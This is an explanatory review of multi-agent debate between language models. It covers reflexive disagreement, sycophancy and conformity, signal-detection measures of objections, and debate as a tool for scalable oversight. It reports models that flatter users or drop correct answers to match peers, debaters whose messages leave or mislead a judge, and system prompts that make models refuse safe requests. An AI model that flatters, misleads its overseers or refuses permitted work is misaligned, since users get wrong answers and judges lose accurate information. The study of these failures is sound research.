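# Reflexive disagreement in debates between language models, and how instruction wording affects it

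## How multi-agent debate works

In multi-agent debate, several language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer the same question, read one another's answers, and reply or revise over one or more rounds. Researchers call each participating instance an agent. Each agent has its own instructions and conversation history, even when all the agents are copies of one model. Researchers hope that agents will catch errors a single model would miss, which depends on how the agents disagree. Disagreement is reflexive when an agent would have objected whether the other agent's claim was right or wrong. More often, agents make the opposite mistake and agree too readily, which is called sycophancy.

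In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies published between 2023 and mid-2025 and found no accepted definition of debate. Their working criteria require two or more AI agents that work on the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. These criteria exclude one-way feedback and a single model criticising its own draft.

### One debate, round by round

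Estornell and Liu (2024) describe the basic procedure in *Multi-LLM Debate*. In round 0, each agent sees only the question and answers it. In every later round, each agent sees the question and all the answers from the previous round, then gives a new answer. The debate stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the agents agree.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents are asked how many gems are in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, the first agent gets the algebra wrong, tries some values and answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After the first exchange, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560, while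 the second stays at 595. After another exchange, both give the correct answer, 595. The first agent's last message says it agrees with the second agent but contains no new calculation, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it checked the sum or copied it.

Debate designs differ in when agents speak and how the outcome is decided. Motger and colleagues found that agents answer simultaneously in 47% of published designs and take turns in 42%. When they take turns, early speakers can anchor the rest. The agents decide the outcome collectively in 52% of designs, usually by majority vote, and a designated judge decides in 39%. Some designs combine a vote with a judge. In the logic-puzzle debates in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), agents argue over one character in the puzzle at a time, adjust their own answers, then vote, and a supervising model breaks ties.

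### Two protocols from 2023

Much of the later work builds on two designs published in May 2023. Both were tested on models that are now several generations old, but their instructions still serve as templates.

Du and colleagues' protocol is cooperative: all agents get the same prompts, and none is assigned a side. After answering, each agent sees the others' solutions in the next prompt, with instructions to use them "as additional information" and give an updated answer. The main experiments ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds. The agents were rather agreeable, which the researchers tentatively attributed to training on human feedback. Wording that encouraged agents to keep their own solutions produced longer debates and better final answers.

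Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced the adversarial protocol in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to address what they called degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. In their protocol, an affirmative agent gives its view. A negative agent is told "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and asked for reasons and an answer. This instruction is set before the affirmative agent has said anything. A judge reads each round and ends the debate once it sees a solution. If three rounds pass without one, the judge extracts an answer from the whole record.

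One of their test questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four rather than the tempting three, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. The negative agent pointed this out, and the judge accepted four. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote over repeated samples, and 37.0% with debate.

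That result depends a good deal on the choice of questions. An agent told to object will usually be right to do so if the model's first answer is wrong about three times in four, but if the model is right nine times in ten, most of the objections will be false challenges, meaning objections to correct claims. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) later tested both protocols with the same models on a wider range of tasks and found the cooperative one more robust.

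### Where instructions enter

A designer's wording can reach an agent through its system prompt, its role, the instruction attached to each turn, and the output format.

The system prompt is text that comes before the conversation and applies throughout it. Personas are usually defined there. Motger and colleagues divide a persona into background (what the agent knows), personality (how it argues) and stance (the position it must defend). Of these, only the stance determines in advance whom the agent will oppose.

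A role is an agent's job in the procedure, such as debater, judge, summarizer, or moderator. It can also imply a stance, since a "critic" or "devil's advocate" is meant to object. The per-turn instruction comes with the other agents' answers, so it affects how an agent reads them as it decides on its own. For example, an agent told to "use these as additional information" reads the same text for a different purpose than one told to "find what is wrong with these."

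The output format determines what one agent can learn about another's reasoning. In the ten-agent debates in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), each agent had to give a rationale, a final answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The other agents then saw the answer, the score and at most 140 tokens of the rationale (roughly a hundred words), with the most confident agent listed first. If the decisive step of an objection came after that limit, the other agents could see the disagreement but not the main reason for it.

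Instructions that seem designed to make agents disagree, such as giving them different personas, can fail to do so. When Du and colleagues gave their agents personas such as professor, doctor and mathematician, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They used only 100 questions, with a margin of error of more than four points, so the gain could be noise. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a much larger test on 23 small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). For each model they built eleven three-persona teams, ranging from near-duplicates to the most dissimilar trio available. On three of the benchmarks, teams of near-duplicates scored 4 to 7 points lower than plain debate, and the most varied teams recovered only part of the loss. Making the personas more different did not change how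 often the agents' opening answers disagreed. The personas were eccentric (one was a Zen master who speaks in koans), and milder ones may do less harm.

### Debate for an answer, debate for a judge

Besides producing better answers, debate can help a judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does, a problem known as scalable oversight. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having AI agents argue before a human, who decides. Assigned opposition is part of this design because it gives each debater a reason to expose the other's weak points. Debate succeeds here if the judge decides better with it than without it. According to Ferreira and colleagues, this line of work has found the clearest benefits where the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

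Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, set out what a judge can gain. The judge starts with some odds that a claim is true. Given what the judge already knows, a message m should shift the logarithm of those odds by

log [ P(m | claim true) / P(m | claim false) ].

If a debater would send the same message in either case, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and an ideal judge learns nothing from the message. Debaters who care only about winning can settle into this pattern, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. Agents who care only about agreeing, by contrast, discard disagreements that would have informed the judge.

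The babbling result is a worst case. It shows that competition by itself guarantees no improvement, and Chen and colleagues accept that Khan and Kenton, each with their own co-authors, reported settings in 2024 where competitive debate did inform the judge. Real judges can also do worse than learn nothing, because confident rhetoric misleads them. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments on spotting errors in model output, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better single model for four of six pairs of models. (The score, F2, weights missed errors heavily.)

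### Why designers want disagreement

Asking for opposition is risky, but one reason to do it is that without any, further debate may not change the group's view. Estornell and Liu prove, under simplifying assumptions, that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the group's leading interpretation falls towards zero. A large bloc of similar answers outweighs both the dissenting answers and the question itself. The more agents share a misconception, the lower their average accuracy at the end. Adding more models may not help, since models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes.

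In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a team of Ministral 8B agents worked on hard arithmetic word problems. A correct answer was present somewhere in the group 53.0% of the time, but the group's vote selected it 20.7% of the time. Conformity only partly explains this gap, because the agents mostly abandoned correct answers without converging on a shared one. But on a harder academic test, agents in all three of the study's teams adopted the previous round's most common answer at least 70% of the time.

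Useful disagreement starts with agents that know different things or make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated that a judge that always sided with whichever of two models was right would reduce errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of the same model. The agent with the right answer has to keep it long enough, and support it well enough, for the others to notice, but no agent has to object on principle.

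### The comparison with voting

A debate among three agents over three rounds generates nine answers. Sampling a model nine times independently and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, also helps without any debate. If the model is even slightly more likely to give the right answer than any other, the most common answer is more likely to be right than a single sample. A debate may therefore outperform one agent only because it generates more answers. Testing whether the exchange added anything requires comparing the debate with a vote over a similar number of independent answers.

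Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote, and debate did better, scoring 81.8% on arithmetic against 69.0% for the vote. But the vote seems to have pooled only one answer from each of three agents, fewer than the debate generated. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by comparing a vote on five agents' opening answers with the result after debate. The vote scored higher on average across seven benchmarks, although it used fewer generations. For one of their two main models, most of the gap came from arithmetic and grade-school mathematics, and debate was slightly ahead on medical and commonsense questions.

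A small example illustrates their explanation. If an agent's belief is a tally, with three units for the right answer and two for a wrong one, it answers correctly 60% of the time. Five agents with this tally will on average give three right answers and two wrong ones. Adding those makes the tally six to four, which is still 60%. The belief may rise or fall in any single debate, but its expected value stays the same, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The model's weakness is that it counts answers but leaves out arguments. An agent that can recognise a sound argument will give right answers more weight than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this account alongside a rival one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that debate can beat the opening vote under certain conditions.

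In most recent measurements, debate performs about as well as independent sampling. Ferreira and colleagues compared each debate with nine independent samples and found that debate tied on three tasks and lost on commonsense questions, while using 3.4 times as many tokens. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. They also found that long transcripts had been silently overflowing the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and fixing this erased a 1.8-point deficit for debate. But debate came out ahead in *MADIAVE* (2025), which gave each method ten model calls to infer unstated attributes from text and images. A collaborative protocol designed by Chen and colleagues, which asks debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, also beat voting on an equal budget.

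| Study and models | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, best debate variant | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, best debate variant | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, mean of 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 85.7% | 87.9% | 86.7% |

These are small or older models, partly because debate cannot improve results on a benchmark that a leading model already solves. It is unknown how the comparison would come out for the strongest current models on problems they still fail.

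Debate can also change many answers even when it ties with voting on average. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beat voting overall, with many wins and losses cancelling out. If debate corrects ten wrong answers but makes ten right ones wrong, accuracy is the same as if no answer had changed.

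## What reflexive disagreement is

In the gem-counting debate, one agent answered 560 when the correct total was 595. Suppose another agent had replied that 560 was wrong. The objection would be correct, but it could still be reflexive, which it would be if the agent would have objected to 595 too. If the agent objected because it redid the sum and got a different total, its disagreement is grounded, meaning that it disagrees because of evidence about the claim and would not disagree without that evidence.

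"Reflexive disagreement" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. It applies whenever an agent would have objected regardless of what the other agent said, whether it was told to object in its prompt or picked up the habit in training. The phrase implies nothing about motive or about what happens inside the model.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) defines sycophancy similarly. A model is sycophantic if it would have answered the same content differently had the user expressed the opposite opinion. A reflexive objector has the reverse fault, since it objects whether the claim is right or wrong. A transcript shows the response to only one version of the claim, so reading it isn't enough to identify a reflexive objection.

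### Honest error and stubbornness

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's replies by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement and answering 6 is correct disagreement. If the user says 6, answering 6 is genuine agreement and any other answer is incorrect disagreement. In a debate, incorrect disagreement is a false challenge. These labels describe outcomes, and a model that disagrees reflexively produces both correct and incorrect disagreement.

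An agent can also disagree incorrectly because it has miscalculated. If it works out 18 − 12 as 5, it will object to a peer's answer of 6, but it would withdraw the objection if it redid the subtraction correctly. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues analyse only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The same filter helps identify reflexive disagreement. If an agent gets 6 on its own and then disputes a peer's 6, ignorance is probably not the cause, though it could be, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

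A stubborn agent refuses valid challenges and keeps a wrong answer. It may dispute every answer that differs from its own, which looks like reflexive disagreement, but it accepts a peer's answer that matches its own. A reflexive objector disputes that answer too. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) measures a related tendency, obstinacy, as an agent's inclination to repeat its previous answer when a peer disagrees, which is stubbornness only if the peer is right.

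Efforts to reduce sycophancy can make models stubborn. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer to each of 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. The researchers found that training models simply to be sceptical of users can lead them to reject true information.

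### Independence and anticonformity

Social psychologists studying conformity met a similar problem. Many of them put conformity and nonconformity at opposite ends of a single scale, which grouped people who make up their own minds with people who do the opposite of whatever the group does. Willis and Hollander (1963), in *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, tested Willis's two-dimensional model. One dimension is how much a person depends on the group, and the other is whether they move towards it or away from it. Independent people know what the group expects and give it no weight. Anticonformists do the reverse of what it expects, so the group determines their behaviour as fully as it determines a conformist's. Willis and Hollander call both conformity and anticonformity "pure dependence behavior".

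In their experiment, 36 students judged whether each of 100 lines was longer or shorter than a stated length, though all the lines were exactly that length. Each student made a judgment, saw what was supposedly a partner's judgment, and judged again. The partner's answers were scripted to agree with the student's first judgment half the time. These agreements were needed to detect anticonformity, because a student who keeps the first answer after the partner disagrees could be either independent or contrary, while independence can't explain switching after the partner agrees.

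Willis and Hollander calculated net conformity as the share of disagreements in which a student moved to the partner's answer, minus the share of agreements in which the student moved away from it. Over the last 20 lines, it averaged 0.60 in a group where the partner appeared to be right 90% of the time, and −0.30 in a group where the partner appeared to be wrong 90% of the time. The groups also had different instructions and rewards, so the partner's reliability may not account for the whole difference. But the students who opposed the unreliable partner most tended to rate that partner "extremely helpful", because they had worked out that they could use the partner's wrong answers to find the right ones.

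Without such a reason, anticonformity seems rare in people. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) cites Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which a unanimous group gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Of 984 responses that could have moved away from the group's answer, only one did, and that one may have been a mistake.

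In a debate, an independent agent may disagree with everyone else, but it would have given the same answer without them. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measures this with an independence rate, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly alone that it still answers correctly in two further settings. In the first, peers who were right in earlier rounds give a wrong answer, so a conformist fails. In the second, peers who were wrong in earlier rounds give the right answer, so an anticonformist fails. Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, had an independence rate of 57.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter version had a rate of 19.6%.

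### Obedience and sycophancy

Nail and colleagues point out that labels such as "conformist" make sense only in relation to a particular source of influence. A teenager who defies his parents may be conforming to his friends. Likewise, an agent instructed to oppose its peers is anticonforming to them while conforming to its designer. Its objections are reflexive, but readers cannot infer from them how it would behave without the instruction or what its own view of the claim is.

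An agent that is told what to say may not even have formed a view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for traces of abandoned answers inside models that have yielded to a majority. It used two-step questions and checked whether a model still internally represented the intermediate fact behind its first answer. In one condition, a coordinator ordered every agent to state a given answer whatever it believed. The reading for the intermediate fact fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in one model, and to 0.04 or less in three others that had started between 0.48 and 0.79. A low reading doesn't prove that an agent has changed its mind. The researchers' explanation is that an agent under such orders need not work out its own answer.

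Sycophancy has the opposite effect to reflexive disagreement in a debate. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes a "disagreement collapse" in which agents echo one another without substantive justification. In Willis's terms, though, sycophancy and anticonformity are both forms of dependence, so making an agent less sycophantic doesn't guarantee that it will become independent.

Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence on whether designers can remove sycophantic agreement without also removing warranted agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the internal directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers of one model but nearly unrelated by layer 25. Strengthening sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement largely unaffected. They did not look for a similar split between correct and incorrect disagreement. *Sycophancy Suppression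 Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports more overlap between yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer in response to real evidence. These behaviours relied on some of the same neurons and attention heads, and methods that reduced one often reduced the other. Both results may be right, because repeating a user's claim is different from revising an answer after feedback.

### Sensitivity and criterion

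Signal detection theory, a long-established tool in psychology, separates an agent's sensitivity (how well it tells wrong claims from right ones) from its criterion (how readily it objects). In this theory, the agent forms an impression of how wrong each claim looks and objects whenever that impression passes a threshold. Wrong claims look worse on average, but impressions vary enough that some right claims look worse than some wrong ones.

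Let H be the share of wrong claims that the agent challenges, and F the share of right claims that it challenges. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods for estimating the two quantities:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right claims, measured in units of their spread. When d' is zero, the agent objects to right claims as often as to wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The agent is reluctant to object when c is positive and objects readily when c is negative.

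Suppose two agents read the same 100 claims from their peers, 60 right and 40 wrong. Agent A, which has no instruction about disagreement, challenges 30 of the wrong claims and 12 of the right ones, so H is 0.75 and F is 0.20. Its d' is 0.674 + 0.842, or about 1.52, and its c is about 0.08. Agent B, which is instructed to disagree, challenges 38 of the wrong claims and 33 of the right ones, so H is 0.95 and F is 0.55. Its d' is 1.645 − 0.126, again about 1.52, but its c is about −0.89. The table adds an agent that challenges 90% of the claims at random.

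| | Agent A | Agent B | Random objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims challenged, of 40 | 30 | 38 | 36 |
| Right claims challenged, of 60 | 12 | 33 | 54 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Criterion, c | 0.08 | −0.89 | −1.28 |
| Share of challenges aimed at wrong claims | 71% | 54% | 40% |

B catches eight more errors than A but is no better at judging claims. It also makes 21 more false challenges, and only 54% of its challenges are sound, compared with 71% of A's. B is still the more useful agent if missing an error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false challenge (21 divided by 8). But a designer who counts only the errors caught will wrongly conclude that the instruction improved B's judgment.

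These rates also put bounds on how much of B's disagreement is reflexive. Suppose the right and wrong claims are otherwise alike, so that B would challenge corrected versions of the wrong claims as often as it challenges the right ones. B would then object to 95% of claims in their wrong version and 55% in their right version. Because these figures add up to 150%, B must object to both versions of at least 50% of claims. So more than half of B's successful challenges would have come even if the claim had been right. For A, the share of claims that draw an objection in both versions is between zero and 20%. The totals aren't enough to identify these objections.

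An instruction might also make an agent object to some claims without reading them. If an agent judged most claims as A does but automatically objected to the rest, and so challenged 33 right claims, as many as B, it would catch only about 34 errors and its d' would drop to about 0.95. A steady d' therefore suggests that the instruction has lowered the agent's threshold for objecting. A falling d' suggests that the agent has stopped reading some claims or has become worse at judging them.

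The comparison assumes that impressions of right and wrong claims have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives an alternative for when they don't. If impressions of right claims had only 80% of the spread of impressions of wrong ones, the adjusted sensitivity would be about 1.49 for A and 1.71 for B, and B would look like the better judge after all. Researchers can check the assumption by collecting confidence ratings as well as yes-or-no decisions. A real comparison would also need far more than 100 claims, because the margin of error on each d' here is more than half a point.

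Experiments outside debate have found models that behave like agent B. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how 13 models responded to safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Average c was 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d'. The sample included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although the newest proprietary models received at most 30 requests each.

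The threshold can also change without an instruction to be critical. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models reviewed recommendations that came with a record of the steps behind them. A more detailed record gave the reviewer more claims to verify, which made it more likely to reject the recommendation, even when the recommendation was correct.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single accuracy score can hide such differences. Two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time. The researchers moved the criterion by altering models' internal activations, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

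Dong and colleagues also found that a few models' apparent reluctance to approve an action came mainly from a bias toward answering "No". Rewording the question so that "No" meant approval revealed this bias. A debating agent that answers "No" when asked whether its peer is correct could have the same bias, in which case it would appear to disagree only because of how the question was phrased.

### Hard cases

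An objection that is right by luck is still reflexive. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with sycophancy in *BASIL*. A model that normally changes its estimates too little may come closer to the rational estimate when it defers to a user, which they call being right for the wrong reason. Reflexive objections are right less often as the peers improve. If only 10 of the 100 claims were wrong and agent B objected at the same rates, about 16% of its challenges would be sound.

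Disagreement is harder to classify when an agent finds a sound objection only because someone told it to look. Suppose an agent would have accepted a proof, but its prompt asks it to check each line, and it finds a sign error. The agent searched because of the instruction, but its objection depended on the error. We can test whether such a disagreement is grounded by keeping the instruction and changing the claim, in this case by giving the agent a correct proof. If the agent would then report no problem, its original disagreement is grounded.

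The rolling-circle debate run by Liang and colleagues is less clear-cut. The negative agent already had instructions to disagree when it saw the answer, so its opposition was reflexive. But its argument about the extra turn was sound, and a judge could check it. The objection itself is no evidence that the answer was wrong, but the argument can be if the agent could not have argued as convincingly against a correct answer.

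Disagreement based on a peer's record is harder to classify, but it is better to call it grounded, though only in evidence about the source. A record of being wrong nine times in ten is evidence about the next answer, and the students with the unreliable partner would presumably have behaved differently with a more reliable one. Their disagreement still counts as reflexive on the simplest reading of the definition, because they would often have opposed a particular judgment even if it had been right. Evidence about the source is also a weak basis for disagreement when an agent can check the claim itself.

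Weng and colleagues found that language models can overuse this kind of evidence. When peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, five models answered incorrectly on an average of 47.2% of the questions they had got right alone. The average was 23.5% when there were no earlier rounds and the peers gave a wrong answer. Weng and colleagues attribute the errors to distrust, but nobody had told the models that the earlier answers were wrong, and a long run of wrong answers might also have confused them in other ways.

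Some disputes have no correct answer, so asking whether an agent would object to a right claim makes no sense. We can ask instead whether it would oppose its peer whichever side the peer took. Bhalla and Gligorić's score works this way, and needs no answer key. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no) ].

A score near zero means the user's opinion makes little difference, a positive score means the model tends to follow it, and a negative score means the model tends to go against it. Across six models and three sets of questions, nearly all the average scores were positive. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 on contested yes-or-no questions, where its score averaged −0.059 overall and −0.35 when the user sounded certain. In the latter case, it said yes less than half as often when the user was sure the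 answer was yes as when the user was sure it was no. This looks like anticonformity, but the effect was strongest when the user's opinion was phrased as a question, and it isn't always clear what a one-word answer to such a question means.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged 11 models on 240 moral dilemmas and compared each result with an otherwise identical conversation without the challenge. This control matters because a model may change its answer merely because someone asks again. When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure shifted their answers towards "no", which an observer could mistake for opposition.

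Even on a contested question, an ideal agent can consider its peers' opinions, since they may carry some information. Atwell and colleagues allow for this by presenting the same opinion twice, once as the user's and once as an unnamed third party's. If the model moves further when the opinion is the user's, they count the difference as sycophancy. The same comparison could detect an agent that accepts a view from a neutral source but rejects it when it comes from a debate opponent.

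## When models oppose others without being told to

Language models usually follow their peers when they aren't told to disagree. In most experiments they give up some correct answers to match a group, especially on hard questions. A few models tend to disagree instead. The clearest case is a Llama model from 2024, which opposed its peers almost every time on one kind of question, whichever answer they gave.

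### How often models follow a group

Most of the evidence comes from versions of Asch's experiment. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again in a new conversation that lists the answers of several other participants. The researchers script those answers, so only one model takes part. They usually define the conformity rate as follows: of the questions the model got right the first time, the share on which it switches to the group's wrong answer.

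In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, from comparing the lengths of lines typed in equals signs to multi-step logic. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer letter without reasons, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time, compared with about 32% for Asch's human participants. The rate fell to 6.7% with a prompt to reason before answering. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest.

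Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found higher rates of conformity in 23 open-weight models facing four wrong peers. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 71.0% on SimpleQA (isolated facts). In more than four in five of these cases, the model switched to the peers' exact answer, so the models weren't just getting confused. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, conformity was higher where accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.92). Conformity was also high for dates and numbers, which a model has to remember because it can't work them out.

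Some of this conformity comes from models abandoning correct answers they had only guessed. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up about 12% of correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. When they counted only correct answers that a model had already kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, conformity fell to 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Models also change their answers without social influence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) followed five GPT-4o agents on questions where their initial answers differed. Of 5,200 answers, 37% were unstable when the agent reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses.

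How often models give in varies widely. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time and a Llama model 90%. Models also give in during live debates, not only scripted ones. Wu and colleagues found that pressure from a majority suppressed agents' own corrections, and that weaker agents could defer to the consensus rather than engage with the evidence.

The newest models conform too, at least when the group's answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word. Each model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times alone and 100 times with each size of group. The group always backed whichever of two words the model had chosen less often. If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted,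 ten peers raised the word's share of answers by 49 percentage points on average. The peers had no effect if the word was far in meaning from the model's favourite.

In this design, opposition would make the group's word less common, and only two of 396 questions showed a significant drop. This is limited evidence against opposition, because the group always backed the less popular word, whose share often had little room to fall. Several words could also reasonably fill each blank, so following the group did little harm.

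### A model that opposed its peers

Hussain and Nielbo point out that experiments using only peers that give wrong answers can't distinguish independence from anticonformity, because the two differ only when the group is right.

Weng and colleagues tested 12 models, each with six scripted peers who were either all right or all wrong. In the prompt, the researchers told each model only that six other players had joined a question-and-answer session. They did not ask it to disagree. The table shows accuracy for some of the models.

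| Model | Alone | Six right peers | Six wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 84.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 70.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1% | 45.4% | 73.7% |

Qwen2-7B copied the group almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 70B did the reverse. Compared with answering alone, it scored worse when its peers were right and better when they were wrong. No other model in the study showed both effects.

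According to the published rates, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned its correct solo answers about 36% of the time when all six peers agreed with them and 9.2% of the time when all six contradicted them. Willis and Hollander looked for this pattern in their students as a sign of anticonformity.

The effect was strongest on 300 questions that ask whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting the peers' answer means choosing the other one. The model opposed its peers on 91.7% of the questions when they were right and on 96.7% when they were wrong. Since the questions were the same both times, the model must have opposed its peers whichever answer they gave on at least 88% of them, which clearly fits the definition of reflexive disagreement.

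In signal-detection terms, the model's sensitivity on these questions was about 0.45 and its criterion about −1.61. Alone, it scored 57.7%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.39 if it had no bias. Seeing its peers' answers made it object to nearly all of them, while it remained about as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Weng and colleagues describe the Llama 3.1 models as resistant to outside guidance, citing that 9.2% rate, the lowest in their study. Judged only by its responses to wrong peers, the 70B model would seem the most independent of the twelve. Their main results table also gives changes in accuracy as absolute values, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Soffer and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but only against wrong majorities, so some of the resistance they found in it could come from the same habit of opposing others.

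It is unclear how far this generalises, because the result comes from one 2024 model, run in a compressed version with one style of prompt. Opposition, like conformity, seems to occur mainly when the model doesn't know the answer. It nearly vanished on questions about when a person was free during the day, where the model scored 98.3% alone and 93.0% when its peers gave the right answer.

### Holding on to an answer

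An agent can also resist its peers by repeating its previous answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* measures this in debates between five copies of a model, where each agent sees its own previous answer and one peer's. Among cases where the two answers differ, conformity is the share in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two shares can add up to less than one, because the agent may give a third answer.

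Models adopted their peer's answer (conformity) more often than they kept their own (obstinacy) in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, adopted its peer's answer to medical questions 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, which adopted its peer's answer to medical questions 40.4% of the time and kept its own 48.6% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the figures were 23.3% and 53.5%.

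There are two reasons an agent might favour one answer over the other. It may find that answer more believable, or it may care whose answer it is. The researchers separate these by treating belief as a tally, much as in the account of debate and voting above:

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total

Here b is the agent's tally for each answer before the update, w is the weight it adds to an answer because of who gave it, and the total is the sum of the tallies after the update. Suppose an agent starts with three units for its own answer and two for its peer's, then adds one unit to its own and two to its peer's. Both tallies are now four, so the agent is as likely to switch as to stay, even though it started with more confidence in its own answer.

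To remove the second reason, the researchers deleted the labels that told each agent which answer was its own. Among copies of one model, the first reason should cancel out on average, leaving no gap. But for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the gap only shrank from 0.302 to 0.157, so the labels explain about half of it. The tally model doesn't explain the rest, which might come from the order of the answers or from chance.

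None of this makes Mistral-7B a reflexive objector, because obstinacy covers only cases where the agent and its peer already disagree.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

A model that checks someone else's work has a job similar to a critic's in a debate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy version. The models couldn't run the code, so they had to decide from reading it whether it met the written requirement.

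The researchers used three prompts. In the first, they asked the model only for a yes-or-no verdict. In the second, they asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation. In the third, the full prompt, they asked for a verdict and then, only if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. They did not say in any prompt that the code was faulty or tell the model to be critical.

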